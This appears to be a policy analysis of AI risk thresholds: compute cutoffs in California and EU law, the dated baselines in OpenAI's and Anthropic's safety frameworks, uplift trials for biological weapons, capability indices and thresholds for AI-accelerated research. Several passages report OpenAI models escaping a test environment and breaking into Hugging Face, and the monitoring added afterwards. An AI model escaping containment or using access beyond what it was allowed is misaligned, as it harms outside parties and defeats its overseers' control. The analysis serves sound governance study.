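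According to backslashN, who cites a later clarification from McCandlish, the figure includes training done after the main run, so Anthropic did not get under 10^26 simply by leaving that training out. But McCandlish did not publish a figure for each model, and "most" allows exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably above 10^26, and that several versions of the smaller Opus are below it. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, which shows that even a well-informed outsider can place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

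Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, although the company also advertises its skill by disclosing this.

If g is 3, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 25 months of progress. It also brings back the problem of how many models the threshold covers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is that a threshold of 10^25 will cover 77 models, compared with 24 at 10^26.

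One of McCandlish's examples, the Hugging Face incident, is less convincing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives different reasons why OpenAI did not have to report it. California requires reports only of incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A lower compute threshold would not have changed either condition.

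Fixing both failures by adjusting the threshold would require moving it in opposite directions. To keep the number of covered models roughly steady, the threshold has to rise about as fast as the largest training runs, which have grown four- to fivefold a year. To keep covering the same capability, it has to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient. A threshold of 10^26 would rise to 6.4 × 10^27 after three years of fourfold annual growth, but fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years of threefold annual efficiency gains. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700, so the regulator has to choose between the two goals.

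### A threshold tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also considered a rolling threshold. In their example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 through 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's compute would reduce the median to between six and eight, and lowering it to about 1/32 would increase the median to between 20 and 24.

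The steadiness comes largely from their assumptions. They give models near the largest run roughly the same share of training compute every year, and they draw the largest run's share from the same range each year, 5 to 50 percent. If total compute grows fourfold, model sizes grow with it, so the number of models that fit into the total stays about the same. The count then depends mostly on how much compute the biggest developer uses compared with everyone else.

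In practice, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run has been less steady, at seven in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI calls this historical trend weak. It projects 11 such models in 2030, but only three if one or two companies outspend the rest and 56 if many keep up. Even so, an agency could plan for a few dozen models more easily than for a total that keeps growing.

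The rolling threshold does worse at covering the right models. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest numerical estimate of training compute for a released model on Epoch AI's list was about 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26. That one release would have raised a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only six are above the new level.

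Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, would probably have fallen below the threshold, with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would have been covered. On an index of general capability that Anthropic uses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The compute estimates are too imprecise for a regulator to have been sure from them whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed the threshold. In any case, the rule would have ranked the two models by training compute rather than capability.

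Under this rule, a developer could also remove its smaller models from coverage with one enormous run. xAI's Grok-2, at 3 × 10^25, would have dropped out of coverage when Grok-3 arrived. The large run would not have to produce a better model, because wasted compute raises the threshold as much as useful compute.

The next jump could be larger. Nesov guesses that a training run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The rolling threshold would then be 1.5 × 10^26 or higher, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be below it. A regulator that replaced California's fixed number with this rule would cover even fewer of those models.

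Secrecy also makes a moving threshold hard to set correctly. Companies usually keep their training compute confidential for competitive reasons, and the largest run may belong to an unannounced model. Suppose the rule sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run. If the largest public run is 3 × 10^26 but a secret one has reached 10^27, the regulator will set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 instead of 10^26. The lower threshold covers more models than intended, which is fairly harmless, but the regulator doesn't know about the model that matters most. When the secret run is disclosed, the threshold more than triples and some models are no longer covered.

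A developer that knows only its own compute figure cannot tell whether it is within a factor of ten of a rival's. A government could solve this by requiring confidential reports from every large developer and publishing a new threshold each quarter, but it would then need a fixed threshold to decide who has to report.

### Computing that the count leaves out

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that estimates usually include only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out earlier test runs and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. California and the EU count some or all of the later training, but a rolling threshold requires every developer to count the same way,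 because one company's full total can't be meaningfully compared with another's pretraining total.

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability after pretraining, but pretraining loss does not reflect this later stage at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 are also level on loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points less than OpenAI's o3 despite having a lower loss, which normally means a stronger base model.

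Counting reinforcement learning toward a compute threshold helps only if it uses a lot of compute, which may then push the developer over the threshold. The total barely changes if a short, well-designed stage produces the same capability gain. Fine-tuning and similar steps have traditionally needed far less compute than pretraining, so including them makes the total more accurate but not a much better guide to capability.

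Some models also perform better when they use more compute to answer. OpenAI's o1 was an early example, and Epoch AI could not estimate its training compute from test scores because this extra compute would distort the estimate. A law could count the compute used for answers too, but the count would be hard to interpret. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training. The total across millions of users can exceed training compute by orders of magnitude, but it mostly measures how popular the model is. The amount per answer is often a setting that someone can change after the model is released and the regulator has classified it.

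### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this. The news site Transformer, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, argued in 2024 that compute should determine only which models developers must test for dangerous capabilities, and that restrictions should depend on the test results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly treats compute as a way to select models for closer examination.

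The case for a filter is that, without one, a government looking for dangerous models would have to demand expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands that were plainly not dangerous. Large companies could afford that, but many startups could not. Transformer also points out that the number of users, another possible filter, is known only after release, when the harm may already have happened.

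This answers the complaint that fixed thresholds cover too many models, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to run a round of tests and complete some paperwork. Governments can lighten even that burden by reducing the duties on models that turn out to be less risky or by excluding some models from the rules altogether, as Kumar and Manning suggest.

The reply is much weaker for models that a threshold misses. If a dangerous model is below the filter, nobody has to test it, so the second stage cannot correct the mistake. Transformer's case depended on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. By the end of 2026, several leading models were below the threshold in American law, although the most capable one may still have been above it.

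A compute threshold still excludes nearly everyone. Nesov guesses that even with the newest training methods, a developer would need about 10^26 operations to match Claude Fable 5.0. If that is right, a threshold of 10^25 would cover such a developer and still exempt almost every university and small company. A second criterion could cover some models below the threshold if they do as well on tests as those above it. Transformer called a similar clause in drafts of SB 1047 "a bit of a fudge", but defended it as acceptable in an industry that changes so fast.

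California may come to rely less on its compute threshold. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development and use. If those standards took effect, models trained with less than 10^26 operations would no longer be exempt from every check, but the state would have many more models to oversee.

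Whether a filter should rise or fall over time depends on test results. Transformer suggested raising it slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers would ever have to comply. That makes sense as long as tests at the current level reveal nothing dangerous, because the first dangerous model is then likely to be larger. But once a model has shown a dangerous ability, other developers will be able to reproduce it with less computing each year, and the filter has to fall in step with the amount required. The laws in force have no schedule for lowering it.

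## What do company frameworks and tests compare a model with?

Governments mostly let developers decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. The leading companies have published frameworks that describe such abilities and the safeguards each ability requires. For weapons, most of these descriptions depend on what people could do without the model. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the AI models of 2023, while several other companies give no date. The tests that companies run before a release usually measure something else, such as how the model's scores compare with those of human experts.

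### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with basic technical training, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what novices could do with unlimited access to the "baseline of tools available in 2021".

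OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a novice in this comparison has search engines, scientific papers and specialist software, but no capable chatbot. The year also helps determine which dangers OpenAI tracks. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021") and without frontier AI. Without the date, a harm that last year's models made possible might no longer count as new, because those models are no longer at the frontier.

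OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology has no baseline. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by engineering a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means in a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

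Suppose that by 2028 anyone can download a model that does most of what such a specialist does. Without the footnote, Anthropic could argue that its next model replaces nobody, because the team would otherwise have used the free one. The footnote keeps the specialist as the alternative, but it begins with "e.g.", so it illustrates the comparison without strictly defining it. Another weakness is that the threshold describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to these weapons without giving a date for "currently". If AI made the expertise plentiful and laboratory equipment became the main obstacle, a literal reader might conclude that the threshold no longer applied to any model.

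Anthropic's lower threshold has no date either, so "significantly help" could mean compared with a textbook or with last year's chatbot. Anthropic does use a dated baseline for the safeguards at this level, promising to keep its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, at least as robust as the first ones it introduced. This prevents gradual loosening, but attackers keep improving, so equally robust classifiers may protect less each year.

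The choice of 2021 or 2023 as the baseline year affects the result. The chatbots of 2023, such as GPT-4, could already explain laboratory methods in plain language. Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes that help, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline leaves it out, so it counts toward the new model's effect. If both companies tested the same model on the same people and task, the model would probably look more dangerous against OpenAI's baseline.

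Other companies' frameworks from 2025 are looser. Amazon's sets its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" to a non-expert seeking to produce and deploy a weapon. Public tools include more capable AI every year, so the same wording allows more capable models each year. Microsoft's also compares a model with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta's reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, which a model arguably can't do if a rival model already enables it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without fixing a year for the comparison.

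Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, set fixed limits in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025. The limits are "red lines" that no system should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory tested leading models that month and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line. The red lines are absolute thresholds, although their meaning can drift if the tests behind them change.

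### Is OpenAI keeping 2021?

OpenAI's baseline may change soon. In May 2026, the company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI has kept the two levels so far. Its *Path to Astra* used them in September to explain the release of GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorted tests by them in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's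 new training practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November, with sections on containing models during research and monitoring them after release.

It is unclear whether OpenAI will also keep the 2021 baseline. The summary of the High threshold for biology in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "meaningful assistance" to novices but no year. This is weak evidence of a change, since a summary can leave out details. But if the rewritten framework also omitted the year, OpenAI could choose a later baseline without changing the text.

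### Cyberattacks

Neither company has a dated baseline for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include them. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Read literally, this means that once one model has removed a bottleneck, a later model can't qualify by removing the same one. The examples don't fit that reading well, because they describe what a model can do regardless of other models.

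The Critical threshold is closer to an absolute one. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general instruction. But what counts as "hardened" depends on how well people defend their systems, and defenders use AI too. A system that counts as hardened in 2026 may look poorly defended in 2028, so a model that is Critical now could fall below the threshold without changing. This drift would be reasonable, because the model would be less dangerous.

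GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and its results show how quickly a fixed test can become too easy. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards credit for each step toward taking control. Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the given flaw and instead used a different one it remembered.

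OpenAI therefore built another version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. The new version gives better evidence of skill, but later models will have training data that extends past the disclosure of its flaws. OpenAI will then need another set, and a score of 60 percent on flaws from 2027 may not mean the same as 60 percent on flaws from 2026.

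### When does a developer have to test again?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists the timing and frequency of tests among the features that company policies share. Thorough tests take weeks of expert work, so companies often save them for models that are clearly better than those they have already tested. This practice is a step trigger, which resembles a step rule but requires a test, and safeguards follow only if the result is bad.

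Anthropic used to specify numerically how large a step in a model's development required a new assessment. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute.

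Anthropic's original policy also used a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold. With that buffer, a model could grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic later dropped the fixed buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to determine how large it should be.

A trigger based on effective compute has the advantage that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, developers use three times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold rise then takes about seven and a half months. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, it would take less than four months. But effective compute may miss gains from reinforcement learning, which is presumably why the old rule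 also counted months of later training.

The current policy has no such number. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. A model used only internally needs an analysis if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models already analyzed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

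This wording partly fixes a weakness of step rules, which can miss a long series of 15-point gains if the trigger is 20 points. Anthropic compares each new model with the ones it has analyzed, so small gains add up across the releases it skips. After two 15-point gains without an analysis, the newest model is 30 points above the last analyzed one and triggers a review.

However, a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, also counts as a public analysis. A company could include a brief analysis in every card, raising the baseline by 15 points each time, and never have to publish anything more. The regular Risk Reports guard against this because they are due even if no model has made a large step.

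Under OpenAI's framework, testing covers any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not address. The examples include every frontier model the company plans to release, and small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer can only discover an unexpected increase by testing the update, so the rule works only if the company also runs some low-effort tests on models it does not expect the rule to cover.

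Since August 2026, OpenAI has used one of its own models as a reference point too. Constantin reports that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above", which takes about 20 percent more computing. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it.

It is unclear whether this anchor is dated or rolling. In August, the latest Sol was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Unless the rule specifies a version, someone could take "Sol" to mean the newest one, and a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could then escape monitoring.

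### From a sentence to a score

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with 2021. The four question sets that it regularly uses for this threshold involve no novices and no tools from 2021. The model answers alone, and OpenAI compares the score with that of human experts. These were the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Human comparison | Line | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
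|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 36 virologists, about the 80th percentile | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on published lab protocols | 19 scientists, 80th percentile | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on hands-on knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 12 scientists, 80th percentile | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

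Astra passed three of the four lines, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the hands-on questions, Astra's result depends on how evaluators treat refusals. OpenAI counts them as correct so as not to underestimate the model, which raises Astra's raw score by the equivalent of 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out. By its method, Astra would score 38 out of the remaining 44, or 86 percent. Astra is above the line by both methods, although its raw score is well below it.

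Expert scores are a stable baseline because the experts have already taken the tests, and their results do not change as AI improves. But a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge. Even with the model's help, a novice might ask the wrong questions, misunderstand the answers or lack the manual skill. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with real people may still change its conclusion. It made a similar choice earlier when it treated *ChatGPT agent* as High without "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice in this way.

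For the Critical threshold, OpenAI compares Astra with specialist software and with cutoff scores that outside experts helped to set. In one test, which OpenAI is now retiring, a model had to design DNA sequences that beat those of Ledidi, a free design program, 90 percent of the time. Astra's sequences beat Ledidi's 11 percent of the time. In another test, still in use, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package genetic material. Astra scored 0.528, above the 0.288 scored by a simple baseline using an open protein model but below the cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI calls the cutoffs on its four current tests preliminary, and three of those tests are new.

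Outside testers often compare a model with its predecessors instead. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". This comparison is useful to readers who know how capable the earlier models were. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra High, so the absence of a step change is not reassuring.

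### Uplift trials and their comparison groups

An uplift trial comes closer to what the thresholds describe. Researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly divide them into two groups, which get the same task and time limit. One group can use the model, often a version without its usual safeguards, and the other works without it. Graders who don't know which group each person was in then score the results. Because assignment was random, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the model.

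Researchers still have to decide what the comparison group may use. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with web search alone, 20 percent with a model from 2023, and 40 percent with either the new model or a rival's current model.

| The comparison group has | Its success rate | Success with the new model | Uplift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10% | 40% | 4× | 30 points |
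| A 2023 model | 20% | 40% | 2× | 20 points |
| A rival's current model | 40% | 40% | 1× | none |

A threshold of 3× would trigger safeguards only with the first comparison group, even though four in ten people succeed with the new model in every row. If the comparison group succeeds with probability p, uplift also can't exceed 1/p, because the success rate with the model can't exceed 100 percent. If half the comparison group succeeds, uplift is only 2× even when everyone using the model succeeds.

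The choice of baseline matters just as much with real data. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a trial in which people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.5× for Opus 4 over the internet-only group. Compared with the Sonnet 4 group, the uplift would be 1.5×.

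Laboratory work is a harder test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis estimated the typical uplift at about 1.4×, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect for models of that time, but it is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

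*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with Active Site's results suggests that in 2025, models could supply knowledge much more easily than laboratory skill. It also means that a company has to name the task when it describes a model's uplift.

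All three trials gave the comparison group access to the 2025 internet. This is close to OpenAI's baseline, except that search engines now display AI-written answers and much of the web is newer than 2021. Even if organizers block chatbots, they can't easily recreate the 2021 web.

Anthropic's baseline raises a different problem, because the best models of 2023 have to remain available for comparison. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. Open-weight models from 2023 can still be downloaded, but they were not the best of that year. A company that plans to use a baseline from a past year for long should keep a working copy of the old models, or run the comparison groups now and store the results.

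### Who will still work without AI?

The number of people available for a no-AI group is also shrinking. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. The programmers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

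METR started a follow-up that August with newer tools, and announced in February 2026 that it would have to change the design. Some programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which also discouraged people.

The returning programmers were now an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits were an estimated 4 percent faster. METR did not trust either figure. Both are probably too low, because participants may have withheld the tasks on which AI would help them most.

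Another error could make uplift look too large. People who have learned a skill with AI may be worse without it than people were in 2021. Suppose that 10 percent of novices could do a task in 2021, but only 7 percent of today's novices can do it without AI. If 40 percent succeed with the new model, its uplift is 5.7× compared with today's novices and 4× compared with those of 2021. Researchers can't tell from the trial alone how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from lost practice.

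Keeping a comparison group from using AI may be easier in weapons trials for now, because they recruit novices who have no habit of using it in the laboratory. But these trials last longer than a programming task, and participants could use AI on their phones. Stored results from earlier comparison groups would help here too, if later trials used the same tasks, the same grading and similar people.

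### A common scale for old and new tests

Tests without human participants are cheaper, but models keep scoring at or near the maximum. OpenAI has retired two of its cyber tests for this reason and is considering retiring two of its biology tests. Scores on a replacement test cannot be compared directly with earlier scores, and a threshold defined as a score on the old test loses its meaning.

Epoch AI's answer is its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. It assigns each model a capability c, and each test a difficulty d and a slope a, which indicates how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

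score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI looks for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the published scores at once. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 scores 88 percent on it, one at 170 scores 98 percent and one at 180 scores 99 percent, so the test barely separates the top two. On a new test with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, the three models score 12, 50 and 73 percent. The model at 150 has taken both tests, so its scores show how much harder the new one is. Evaluators can then retire the old test and keep the scale, as long as enough models take both.

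With such a scale, a regulator could record the best score of 2023 as a dated anchor and recognize the same level of ability years later on entirely different tests. Epoch AI's estimates for old models can shift slightly as new results come in. The kind of ability the scale measures can also change. If the early tests are exam questions and the later ones are long programming tasks, a ten-point gain in 2026 may reflect a different kind of ability from a ten-point gain in 2023.

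Companies have begun to use the method themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" among the parts of that model's system card. Such an index could put a number on a phrase like "significantly more capable", but it is a poor substitute for a weapons test. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model it had broadly released, yet Astra scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the virus-shell test and six points lower on one of SecureBio's biology tests. A trigger based on general capability could have required new biology tests when little had changed, and it could also miss a model that improved in biology alone. Evaluators could build a linked scale from biology tests only, but they would have to run each new test on the older models, including models that their developers have since withdrawn.

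## How can "faster AI progress" be a threshold when AI already does research?

AI developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and help train the next models. If this makes progress much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Some companies therefore have a threshold for the pace of AI development as well as for particular abilities. They compare the pace with a past rate of progress, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on which period a company picks and what it thinks would have happened without AI.

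### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a detailed threshold of this kind, covering AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now the company assesses this only for AI research, because faster progress there could quickly lead to the other dangers.

A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which Anthropic has to observe or expect AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the pace of two baselines:

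- the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research
- the fastest pace it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models

It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

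Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold. A doubled pace therefore means about 81-fold growth in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold (2 × 9). If computing still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years.

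The invented figures below, in points per year on a capability scale, show how the two baselines work together.

| Situation | Fastest past pace without AI's help | Pace expected now without AI's help | Actual pace | Actual pace ÷ higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Computing and hiring surge | 10 | 18 | 22 | 1.2 |
| AI doubles a steady pace | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |

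Only the last case meets the threshold. In the first, AI has doubled what researchers would otherwise achieve, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly to clarify how it applies to that case. In the policy's changelog, the company explains that if AI offsets a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect steady progress rather than further acceleration. Anthropic wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, and admits this has proved hard to define.

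That reason makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it is less convincing if the danger is that people lose track of how a company builds its models. When AI supplies half the progress but the overall pace hasn't doubled, the staff may understand as little of the AI's work as they would if it had.

### Why the comparison period matters

Suppose the pace of progress grows 1.5 times a year, starting from the 9-fold gain in Anthropic's example.

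| Year | Pace compared with the year before | Pace compared with year 0 | Yearly gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 9-fold |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | about 140-fold |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.38 | about 1,660-fold |

A company will see a doubling before the end of the second year if it keeps year 0 as its baseline, but it will never see one if it compares each year with the one before.

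Anthropic's historical baseline is closer to the fixed anchor, because it excludes periods when AI contributed significantly to research. But the policy does not specify the year when those contributions began. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. If the faster pace lasted three model generations before AI's help became significant, it could become the new baseline. A baseline of 15 points a year might then rise to 22, and the pace needed to cross the threshold would rise from 30 to 44. The three-generation requirement prevents a single unusually fast release from raising the baseline.

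OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses 2024 as its baseline. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of it is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This fivefold pace is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. In the example of 9-fold yearly growth, it would mean growth of about 59,000-fold in a year.

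Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to AI progress accelerating substantially from "historical rates", but it gives no baseline year and no multiple for the acceleration. By 2028, someone could use 2026 and 2027 as the historical baseline.

Even a baseline fixed to a past date can include an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which they train to work through problems step by step. A threshold set relative to the second half of 2024 would therefore require progress nearly twice as fast as the same threshold set relative to 2023.

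### Twice the progress takes far more than twice the research

Anthropic warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gap between the two. AI can speed up the search for better training methods, but overall progress also depends on how fast computing grows. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because of uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

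Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

progress in methods ∝ √(labor × computing for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling this progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues.

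The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If labor's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the 4- to 9-fold range would shrink to about 2.7- to 4.8-fold. If it were 0.3, the range would be about 10- to 39-fold. So to tell whether it has crossed the threshold, a company has to know both how productive its employees are and how much experiments limit them.

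Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 through 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding tools alone had by then more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, Cotra thinks doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output.

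### Anthropic's determination in November 2026

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was also less confident than before that it was below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that put the speedup closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

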